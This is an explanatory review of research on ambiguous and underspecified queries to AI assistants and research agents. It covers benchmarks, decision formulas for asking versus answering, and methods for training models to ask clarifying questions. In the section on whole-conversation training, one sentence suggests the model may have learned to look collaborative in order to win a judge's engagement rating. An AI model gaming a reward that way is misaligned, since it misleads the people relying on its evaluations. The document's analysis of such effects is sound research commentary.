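In the earlier ranking example, a pipeline that kept three passages would drop the one on parental leave. The only leave figure in the context would then be 25 days, so the search would determine how the question was interpreted before the model began its answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), most RAG pipelines reduce an ambiguous query to a single interpretation in this way.

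Documents can also be a legitimate reason to narrow a question, since a supplied passage or database naturally limits the plausible readings (*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, 2025). But if a search returns no parental leave page from a handbook, the model can't tell whether the handbook lacks one or the search missed it.

Search errors also tend to favor the better-known meaning. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) tested search systems on people and things that share a name, using queries with enough detail to identify the right one. Every system was about twice as likely to fetch wrong documents for the less popular ones as for the most popular one with the same name. Those systems are old, but a handbook that mentions annual leave on twenty pages and parental leave on one could lead to similar errors.

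Searching again doesn't necessarily correct a wrong reading. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) describes an agent that received the query "chris cornell she's going to change the world". The user was looking for "Can't Change Me", the Chris Cornell song with that lyric. The agent first searched for the query as written. Its second search left out the singer's name, and its third returned documents about a song called "Changed the World". The agent finally answered "Eric Clapton", who recorded "Change the World".

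Better documents can leave much of the problem of underspecified questions unsolved. For GPT-4o mini, Su and Cardie found that supplying passages widened the accuracy gap between clear and ambiguous questions from 5.4 to 16.4 points. They suggest that the passages provide knowledge the model lacks but can't show what the user meant.

### Research agents with incomplete queries

Wen and colleagues measured how much harm such guesses do in deep research agents. To learn what people leave out of their queries, they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, an open research agent. The researchers rewrote a query whenever the answer didn't satisfy them. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query added information missing from the first. Of these 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked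 precise terminology, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The collection includes only queries that someone rewrote, so it can't be used to estimate how often people omit such details.

A language model then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in queries from three existing benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results by hand. Three agents answered both versions: DR Tulu, GPT-5.4 with the same search tools, and Tongyi DeepResearch. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete query. These are the average scores out of 100 for complete queries and for versions with all three kinds of detail removed:

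| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1 → 29.4 | 47.7 → 30.8 | 45.7 → 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 → 21.5 | 52.4 → 37.7 | 39.1 → 21.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0 → 33.4 | 43.8 → 20.7 | 43.1 → 25.9 |

Removing only the scope or only the terminology also lowered most scores significantly. Removing preferences usually made little difference.

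One query asked about the benefits and risks of nebulized tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu scored 83 on the complete query. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, its answer focused mainly on patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and its score fell to 42. But when the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from a query about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema, the answer still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score. Whether the score drops seems to depend on whether the agent's default happens to match what the user wanted.

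Some of the drop in scores was unavoidable. The judge had the detail about the tonsillectomy and the agent didn't, so even an excellent answer to the shorter query could score badly. Agents that asked for clarification got no reply, and GPT-5.4 asked in 18% of its runs on the least detailed ResearchQA queries. If those runs scored zero and their questions were otherwise typical, they would account for about 11 of the 40 points it lost there. The scores therefore measure the effect of leaving a detail out and never supplying it, not how badly the agents handled the queries they received.

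### Supported answers to the wrong question

The answers moved further from what users wanted, but their citations stayed about as good as before. The share of cited documents that supported the attached claims went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant. A citation can fully support a claim that doesn't address the user's question, such as a sentence about bleeding lungs in the tonsillectomy example.

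Wen and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that underspecification "does not lead to more hallucination". They could check citations for only two agents on two of the benchmarks, and their measure ignores uncited claims. Citation accuracy was also low to begin with, since about half of the documents DR Tulu cited didn't support its claims even when the query was complete.

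*MRAG-Suite* (2025), which tests systems that retrieve images as well as text, found a hallucination rate of 58.7% on 200 ambiguous queries and 49.2% on 200 clear ones. But the two sets contained different questions, and the ambiguous ones may have been harder in other ways. Wen and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of missing detail because they compared two versions of the same question. It still seems too early to say that vague questions never produce more unsupported content.

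With all the details removed, the agents showed no awareness that anything was missing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark. A smaller share of the words in their search queries came from the user's query, and a larger share did not come from the user, an earlier search or a retrieved document. Wen and colleagues attribute the words in this second group to parametric knowledge.

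Part of this shift could come from how the words were counted. If the user's query no longer contains "tonsillectomy" and the agent searches for that word anyway, the word moves from the first category to the last, although the search is the same. Other changes are harder to explain this way. With all the details removed, the agents moved between aspects of a topic more often, narrowed their searches less, and retrieved more new documents. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch also used fewer terms from those documents in later searches, so reading more didn't lead them back to the missing detail.

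### Does it hurt to state an assumption?

In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it detected no gap. This comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse, because the agents' own behavior determined which runs were in each group. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents miss mild gaps, which they can fill plausibly, and detect severe ones.

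Suppose that 100 queries have a mild gap, which always costs 10 points, and 100 have a severe gap, which always costs 40. An agent states an assumption on 20 of the mild queries and 60 of the severe ones:

| | Mild | Severe | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an assumption | 20 | 60 | 32.5 points |
| States nothing | 80 | 40 | 20 points |

The runs with assumptions lose 12.5 points more, although stating the assumption changed nothing.

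The comparison is also complicated by the mix of benchmarks, which use different scoring methods. On the queries with the least detail, DR Tulu stated assumptions in 51% of its DeepResearch Bench runs and about 13% of its runs on each of the other two benchmarks. To isolate the effect of stating assumptions, researchers could run the same agent twice on the same queries and tell it to state its assumptions in only one of the runs.

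The score also doesn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption. "Assuming you mean annual leave, you get 25 days" and "You get 25 days" would score equally badly on a rubric about parental leave. But an expectant parent who gets the first reply can see what went wrong and fix it with one more message.

### What developers leave out

People who write system prompts omit details too. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, then checked whether GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B also met the other half.

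In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travelers about the weather. Saying which kind of leave an answer covers when the question could refer to several is also a conditional requirement, so an employer probably shouldn't expect a model to do it by default.

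Behavior that the prompt didn't specify was also less stable. When Yang and colleagues moved prompts to a newer version of the same model, 5.9% of the unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one 2024 update, GPT-4o's product descriptions were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. An assistant that mentions both kinds of leave today may therefore stop after an update, even if the handbook and prompt stay the same.

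Stating every requirement also has a drawback, because models miss more of them when the list is long. Models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated one at a time, but when it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama met 79.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success with software that tests which requirements a model needs to have spelled out and drops the rest. These models are now old, and newer ones probably cope with longer lists, but the approach still makes sense. An employer could test the assistant on ambiguous leave questions and add an instruction only if it picks one meaning without saying so.

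### What happens when agents act on a guess

A coding agent can sometimes recover a missing detail from the code itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 reports of real software problems, removing key details. The agents almost never asked about the missing details unless they were prompted to. When they were required to consult a simulated user who had the full report, they solved up to 74% more problems than when they guessed.

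Models filled in missing details differently. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code extensively and tried several solutions, while Qwen 3 Coder sometimes relied on its memory. In a problem about two-digit years, Qwen recalled internet standards, assumed that the program's cutoff year was wrong, and wrote a fix that turned out to be correct. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that such correct guesses may have inflated Qwen's score, and that some models may have seen the problems in training.

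Guessing from memory works better for this kind of problem because programmers share conventions about dates, whereas a model has no convention to rely on when guessing whether an employee who asks about leave is expecting a child.

Newer agents have the same difficulty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 48 computer tasks with different parts of the instructions missing. They judged every run against the original, complete instructions:

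| Left out | Task completed | Intended restrictions respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Inputs or sources | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, most runs visibly failed, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody answered. The agents finished as many tasks as before when the restrictions were missing, but every completed task broke a rule that the user had in mind. This was a harsh test, because the agents couldn't know the unstated rules and the tasks deliberately included tools that broke them, so a person might have failed too. Still, a missing restriction is more dangerous than a missing goal in one way, because someone who checked only whether the work was finished would overlook it. The leave question is more like a missing restriction, since "You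 get 25 days" looks like a finished answer.

### Whom the default answer fits

A model's assumptions affect some people more than others. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, each in English and Chinese, about matters such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. With no system prompt, about 40% of the replies relied on a single country's rules. This rose to about 74% when the system prompt required a single best answer. Under that instruction, 74.5% of the replies to English prompts used US rules, and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese prompts used China's. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, showed the same tendencies.

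When asked about the legal minimum for annual leave, a model could give an employee in Germany who writes in English an answer based on US federal law, which doesn't require private employers to give any paid vacation. An employer's instruction to reply in one short sentence may make this more likely, since it leaves little room to mention other countries. Wang and Suresh used bare phrases rather than real questions, and they couldn't tell whether the pattern came from training or from hidden settings added by the companies running the models.

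The country a model assumes can also affect its medical advice. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), adding one sentence that placed the patient in the US raised the share of replies recommending an emergency room by 47 to 77 percentage points in five languages other than English. In English the rise was 10 points and not significant, which may have been because the model already assumed a US patient. Assumed location can't fully explain the differences between languages, though, because even with the US stated, the model recommended an emergency room in 97% of the Chinese replies and only 40% of the English ones. Each figure comes from only 30 replies.

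In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer vague queries with no information about the user, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit Western users, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults best, and to suit people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. Human ratings agreed moderately with Gemini's on age (correlation 0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly on income (0.28), so the income result is the least reliable.

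The same study shows that details about the user can change a model judge's verdict. Without them, model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39%. When given a plausible set of details, they preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46%, although both models had answered without those details. Human judges barely changed their preference, so the reversal may partly reflect how model judges work through a checklist.

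### Why a groundedness score misses a misread question

Suppose that the employee who asks "How much leave do I get?" is expecting a child and means parental leave. The reply can go right or wrong in two independent ways:

| | Right reading (parental leave) | Wrong reading (annual leave) |
|---|---|---|
| The handbook supports it | "You get 16 weeks." | "You get 25 days." |
| The handbook does not support it | "You get 20 weeks." | "You get 30 days." |

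A groundedness check compares the reply with the handbook, so it can detect whether the handbook supports the reply. Even with a better judge model or more exact citations, it can't detect whether the reply answers the question the employee meant to ask, because that information isn't in the handbook.

Measures of relevance don't solve this problem. RAGAS also has an answer relevancy score, which, as *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) explains, compares the answer with the intent and constraints in the question and penalizes digressions. But the employee's question doesn't express the intent that matters here, so a reply about annual leave is directly on topic for the words the employee typed.

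Checking for completeness helps more, but only if the checker has the right list of important facts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a test should also measure how many of the important facts the answer contains. With complete data on motor races and weather, requiring this coverage reversed the ranking of models. For the leave question, a checker would catch "You get 25 days" if its list included both figures, but would pass it if whoever wrote the list had made the same assumption as the model and included only the annual figure.

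An assistant can often answer the wrong question even when the documents support almost all of its replies. If a share *g* of replies is supported, a share *r* uses the right reading, and the two are independent, the share that meets both conditions is *g* × *r*. Suppose 60% of employees who ask about leave mean annual leave, and the assistant always assumes annual leave. If 95% of its replies are supported, only 57% are both supported and about the right kind of leave. Raising support to 100% would increase this to 60%, while keeping support at 95% and raising the share of right readings to 90% would increase it to about 86%.

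An employer can't measure *r* from the handbook and the replies alone, but can get a clue from employees who rephrase their questions, as the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study did. An employee who asks "How much leave do I get?" and a minute later adds "I mean when the baby comes" is correcting a misreading that would have counted as a success in a groundedness score. Counting these corrections will understate the number of misreadings, because employees who don't notice a misreading have no reason to ask again.

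## When should a model ask, and can it learn to?

An assistant can't learn from the handbook which kind of leave an employee means, but it can ask. Asking takes an extra message, and most employees may mean the obvious kind. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents enough wrong answers to justify the extra message.

### The value of a question

As with the threshold for abstaining, let a right answer score 1 and a wrong one −*L*. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest reading, and suppose the assistant knows the answer for every reading. If it answers at once, it scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. If it asks first and the reply settles the meaning, it scores 1 minus the cost of the question, *c*. Asking is better if

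$$1 - c > p - L(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c < (1-p)(1+L)$$

The right-hand side is the chance of a misreading multiplied by the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. It gives the highest cost at which a question still pays:

| Probability of the likeliest reading | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
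| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

If 70% of employees who ask about leave mean annual leave and *L* is 1, a clarifying question is worth asking even if it reduces the value of a right answer by more than half. If 95% mean annual leave, the limit on that reduction is only 0.1, because the question would not change the answer for 19 out of 20 employees.

These limits are generous to asking, since the reply may not help and the assistant may not know the answer even when the meaning is clear. Let *s* be the chance that the reply settles the meaning, and *a* the chance that the assistant then gets the answer right. If it falls back on the likeliest reading after an unhelpful reply, the condition becomes

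$$c < s\,a\,(1-p)(1+L)$$

With *s* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.9, the limit for the leave question falls from 0.6 to about 0.32.

### Stating the assumption or giving both answers

The assistant could also state its assumption and leave misread employees to correct it. Suppose that a share *n* of the misread employees notice the assumption, and that correcting it costs each of them *r*. Asking is better than stating the assumption only if

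$$c < (1-p)\,\big[(1-n)(1+L) + n\,r\big]$$

This condition is the same as before if nobody notices (*n* = 0) and becomes *c* < (1 − *p*)*r* if everybody does (*n* = 1). At *p* = 0.7, the question then has to be less than 30% as much trouble as a correction, because every employee has to answer the question but only the misread ones have to correct an assumption.

The assistant can avoid the extra message altogether by giving the answer to every reading. This costs the employee a little reading time for each answer they didn't need. The next table compares the average scores if a question costs 0.15, a correction 0.2 and each extra answer 0.03, and if 90% of misread employees notice a stated assumption:

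| Situation | Answer silently | State the assumption | Ask | Cover every reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 readings, *p* = 0.7, *L* = 1 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.85 | **0.97** |
| 2 readings, *p* = 0.95, *L* = 1 | 0.90 | **0.98** | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 20 readings, *p* = 0.7, *L* = 1 | 0.40 | **0.89** | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 20 readings, *p* = 0.7, *L* = 9 | −2.00 | 0.65 | **0.85** | 0.43 |

The costs are invented, and other values would move the boundaries. But the general pattern seems right. Covering every reading wins when there are few of them and each answer is short, as in the leave example. Stating the assumption wins when one reading is very likely or the list would be long. Asking wins when the list would be long and a missed assumption would do serious harm. (Silence never wins here because the calculation treats the words "assuming you mean annual leave" as free.)

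A reply can also cover only some interpretations. If nobody would notice that an interpretation was missing, adding it is worthwhile when its probability *q* multiplied by (1 + *L*) exceeds the penalty for the extra reading. With these values and *L* = 1, an interpretation is worth adding if more than 1.5% of employees have it in mind.

Giving several answers doesn't work if the employee can't tell which one applies, or if the assistant has to act. An assistant that submits leave requests can't book both kinds of leave and let the employee choose later. Wen and colleagues found that runs with stated assumptions lost more quality, but this is weak evidence against stating assumptions, since those runs probably had the harder queries.

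### Estimating the probabilities

An assistant can't use any of these formulas without an estimate of *p*. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, proposed one way to get it, called Intent-Sim. The model writes a clarifying question and then generates ten replies that a user might give. A second model groups replies with the same meaning, and the shares of the groups serve as probabilities. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the simulated replies meant awards won and 20% meant nominations. Intent-Sim then calculates the entropy, which is highest when the readings are equally likely:

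$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An 80–20 split gives 0.72 bits and a 60–40 split 0.97, so the second question has the stronger claim to clarification.

Zhang and Choi let each method ask about a fixed percentage of inputs and measured how much of the possible improvement it captured. Picking 10% of inputs at random should capture about 10% of the improvement, while Intent-Sim captured between 6% and 24%, depending on the task and model. Intent-Sim ranked the inputs better than the alternatives in four of six settings, but its scores in those four were only 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The models were GPT-3 and versions of Llama 2, so newer ones might do better.

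When Zhang and Choi gave every reading of a question equal weight, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they weighted the readings by how often the original annotators had chosen them, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. The gain shrank by nearly half because the model's guess was often what people meant. Tests that use every reading once, such as the one by Dutta and colleagues, therefore make guessing look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

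Entropy also doesn't measure how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose an employer has offices in twenty cities, all with the same leave policy. If an employee asks about leave, asking which office they work in would remove a lot of uncertainty without changing the answer.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, address this with a system called REVOIR, which estimates whether a question would improve the result. They tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries. Before each reply, REVOIR goes through these steps:

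1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. The model drafts five clarifying questions, imagines how the user would reply to each, and updates the weights.
3. It estimates how good its answer would be after each reply, and how good it would be now, minus the cost of the messages.
4. It asks the best question if that scores higher than answering immediately.

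When the first answer ended the conversation, REVOIR gave better answers than agents that simply reasoned before acting. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on reducing uncertainty gave answers nearly as good but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

In another version of the test, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. This fits the calculation above, in which it is better to answer first when corrections take little effort. Ordinary reasoning did not produce the same judgment. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

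REVOIR was also tested on simulated cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. The quality of the questions mattered more than their number. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44%, although it asked five times as many as REVOIR, and an agent that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR.

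CondAmbigQA contains only ambiguous queries, so these results don't show whether REVOIR would bother people whose questions were already clear. The main runs also had no penalty for questions of up to 100 words or replies of up to 50. One language model played the user and another graded the answers. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the grader in 41 of 57.

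### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec lists misunderstanding a task as a risk and gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". In that case, *L* is very high and a correction comes too late. When a mistake would do little harm, OpenAI's fuller rule, described earlier, allows the assistant to guess the most likely reading and proceed.

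According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 Model Spec included "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every rule has an authority level and that the model should prioritize instructions with higher authority. An employer can therefore probably replace the default with its own rule, such as "If a question about leave could mean more than one kind, give the figure for each. Ask before submitting a request."

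The words "when appropriate" leave the model to judge the probabilities and consequences itself. OpenAI also keeps revising the Spec, so this wording may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another on 29 October 2026, with clearer guidance on human intent and side effects.

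### What questions cost the user

In the formula, *c* covers every burden a question puts on the user. The user has to wait, read the question and write a reply, and may have answered it already or not know the answer. Zhang and Choi suggest that a model should ask more often when the stakes are high and less often when time is short.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these drawbacks in a study of 201 people, who wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. The assistants were plain Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and CollabLLM, a specially trained model. CollabLLM's users finished 10.4% faster than the plain model's users and 15.6% faster than the prompted model's. These figures imply that prompting the model to ask questions made people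 about 6% slower. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over."

But people didn't object to questions in general. The plain model's ratings fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings for both assistants that asked questions rose. Satisfaction with CollabLLM was 17.6% higher than with the baseline. Some of its users praised it for raising points they hadn't thought of, though at least one had to repeat information. Writing tasks probably favor questions, because a writer with a rough idea has many decisions to make. An employee who wants one number from the handbook has less reason to want a discussion.

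*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 76 people described pictures so that an AI system could recreate them, then answered an assistant's questions about the details. They could answer up to 15 questions per picture and stop whenever they chose. Although they had been offered a bonus for good results, they stopped after a median of three questions. Employees with no bonus to earn might stop sooner.

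Neither study covers users who can't answer. Participants in the second study could look at the picture throughout, so they could answer almost anything. But an employee may not know whether their contract falls under the 2019 or the 2023 leave scheme, so the assistant would do better to ask when they joined and work out the scheme from the handbook. Good wording can therefore raise *s*, the chance that the reply settles the matter, without making the question longer.

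### Training on the next turn

Models rarely ask unless told to, possibly because raters see only the first reply and prefer one that contains an answer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* describes how to train a model on the result of a question instead:

1. Take a question with several accepted answers, and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
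3. Have each simulated user reply to each clarifying question, and let an answering model respond.
4. Score each question, and the direct answer, by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
5. Train the model to prefer the higher-scoring option in each pair, with ties going to the direct answer.

Suppose that one simulated employee wants the figure for annual leave and another the figure for parental leave, and that the answering model assumes annual leave unless it learns otherwise:

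| First reply | Wants annual leave | Wants parental leave | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You get 25 days." | right | wrong | 1/2 |
| "Do you mean annual or parental leave?" | right | right | 2/2 |
| "Do you work full time?" | right | wrong | 1/2 |

The training would favor asking about the kind of leave. It would favor answering directly over asking about working hours, because of the tie rule.

Under this scoring, a reading that only one employee in a hundred has in mind counts as much as the usual one. The tie rule also means that asking a question wins if it helps just one simulated user, so there is almost no penalty for asking. The formula for the value of asking implies that a model trained this way would ask too often.

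These are the F1 scores for Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA's test questions:

| System | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated next turns | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated next turns | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

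Looking one turn ahead produced better questions than rating single replies. But always asking raised the score almost as much on clear questions (11.7 points) as on ambiguous ones (12.5 points). Clear questions need no clarification, so much of the improvement must have come from something else. The simulated user, GPT-4, had the expected answer in its prompt. The test rejected replies that contained that answer, but a reply can still give a strong hint. The model that answered after a clarifying question was also trained differently from the one that answered directly, which may explain part of the gain.

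The training did little to teach the model when to ask. Llama 2's choice to ask or answer matched human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. A separate classifier matched them 59.0% of the time but led to slightly worse answers (an F1 of 23.9 instead of 24.3). The paper explains that the trained model also avoids asking when it couldn't use the reply. Ambiguity labels don't account for this factor (*a* in the formula), so they aren't the ideal target for deciding when to ask.

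### Training on a whole conversation

Wu and colleagues look further ahead. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation after each candidate reply, typically for two more turns. The score for a conversation is roughly

$$R = S - \min(\lambda T,\, 1) + J$$

where *S* measures how good the finished work is, *T* is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, λ sets how much length counts, and *J* is a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that follow from it. A question therefore earns nothing immediately but can earn a lot if it leads to better work.

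Llama-3.1-8B, working with a simulated user, solved 11.0% of difficult mathematics problems before training, 12.5% with a prompt encouraging questions and 16.5% after training. The trained model also wrote about 30% less text per conversation than the original. The largest gains were in interactivity, as rated by a judge model. Since the reward included a similar rating, training may partly have taught the model to look collaborative.

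Wu and colleagues then tested the model on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous. They had trained this version only on coding conversations:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

CollabLLM distinguished ambiguous from clear questions better than Llama-3.1-8B did, but it asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common ambiguous questions are. If 10 of every 100 questions from employees were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask for clarification on 5 of those and about 25 of the 90 clear ones. If half were ambiguous, its useful requests for clarification would outnumber the needless ones by about two to one.

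### Learning which detail to ask about

Pranav M R and colleagues concentrate on what to ask. They split a detailed description of a photograph into separate details, hide between 1 and 15 of them, and have a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks a simulated user about the picture and then writes its own full description. Its reward is the share of the hidden details it recovered. The assistant tries 32 conversations for each request, and training makes the choices in the higher-reward ones more likely.

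When the simulated user answered one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, training made almost no difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better.

The trained assistant also helped real people, as this comparison of averages per picture shows:

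| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between the generated image and the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer but longer questions, finished sooner and got closer to the target picture. This is good evidence that better questions can save time, because the same people used both assistants and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. Similarity to the target improved only a little in absolute terms, though, and the study doesn't show whether people were happier with the results.

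It also doesn't test the decision to ask, since both assistants kept asking until the person stopped them. In simulations where the trained assistant could decide when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. An employer could build similar training data by removing details from complete questions, such as one about parental leave for a part-time worker with two years' service. The reward would also need a penalty for each question, or the assistant might learn to ask about working hours even when they don't affect the answer.

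### Choosing among answering, asking and abstaining

A handbook assistant must also recognize when asking is pointless, as with the missing sabbatical policy. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system finds the right rule and replies that employees qualify after two years of service. The rule supports this reply, but the reply misleads the person because the system never establishes that they have worked there for only fourteen months.

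Baidya's system answers if no information is missing, asks if the user could supply what is missing, and abstains if no reply from the user would help.

To train a model to make this choice, Baidya combined four existing sets of questions and labeled each example with one of the three actions. A program extracted facts from the source texts and linked them in a graph, with placeholders for missing details. Baidya then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 9,000 examples to read the question and the relevant part of the graph, explain what was missing and choose an action. Separate components write the answer, clarifying question or refusal.

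The trained model scored 55.6% macro-F1 across the three actions. The best untrained system, which used fixed rules to decide when to ask or abstain, scored 35.3%. The trained model did much better at answering (71.2%) and abstaining (63.4%) than at asking (32.6%). It chose the right action in 78.4% of single-turn examples but only 25.6% of those with earlier turns, which is worse than picking an action at random. Baidya attributes this to a length limit that cut off the conversation history. Such low accuracy is a serious weakness for a system that asks questions, because every reply to a question creates a conversation with earlier turns.

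The comparison probably also overstates the benefit of training. The untrained systems were evaluated on a different test set, which had 900 examples divided equally among the three actions. The trained model's input also included a list of missing details, which Baidya's procedure always left empty when the right action was to answer. Any entry in the list therefore ruled out answering, and a real employee's question wouldn't come with such a list.

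Some of the labels for asking are doubtful too. Many come from QuAC, a set of conversations between a student and a teacher. Baidya counted every QuAC turn marked for follow-up as a case for asking, but that mark encourages the student to pursue the topic. It doesn't mean the student's question was unclear. This may be one reason the model learned so poorly when to ask.

REVOIR is a counterexample to Baidya's conclusion that a system can't acquire this judgment without training, at least for deciding whether to answer or ask. It needs no training, and it beat a specially trained model on the cooking tasks. But it used a model with ten times as many parameters on those tasks and does far more computation per reply, so training may still be more efficient for a small model that answers many questions.

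### How far to trust simulated users

Training a model on conversations takes many of them. Pranav M R and colleagues' method runs for up to 300 rounds, each with 8 requests and 32 conversations per request. That makes up to 76,800 conversations, more than any employer could have its staff conduct. Simulated users make the training possible, but they differ from real users in ways that affect what a model learns.

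A simulated user usually has a fixed goal and a complete description of it, whereas real users may be undecided, misunderstand the question or give a wrong answer. An employee might say "annual leave" because they don't know that parental leave is separate. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR coped with an inattentive simulated user, but name testing with real users as a next step.

Skills learned in simulation can transfer to people, as they did in the picture study, but the benefit may shrink. The trained assistant outscored the original by 0.040 to 0.195 on the similarity measures with simulated users, and by 0.014 to 0.034 with people. The tasks weren't identical, however. The human participants wrote their own first descriptions, with a median of 74 words, which may have left less for the assistant to find out.

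Users' patience is particularly hard to simulate. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained an assistant with simulated users who stopped answering at a random point, on average after about two-thirds of the questions. With impatient simulated users, this assistant did no better than the one trained with patient users. Real people answered fewer questions when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had already said what mattered. If so, the formula is wrong to treat the burden of a question as fixed, because it depends on what the user has already told the assistant.
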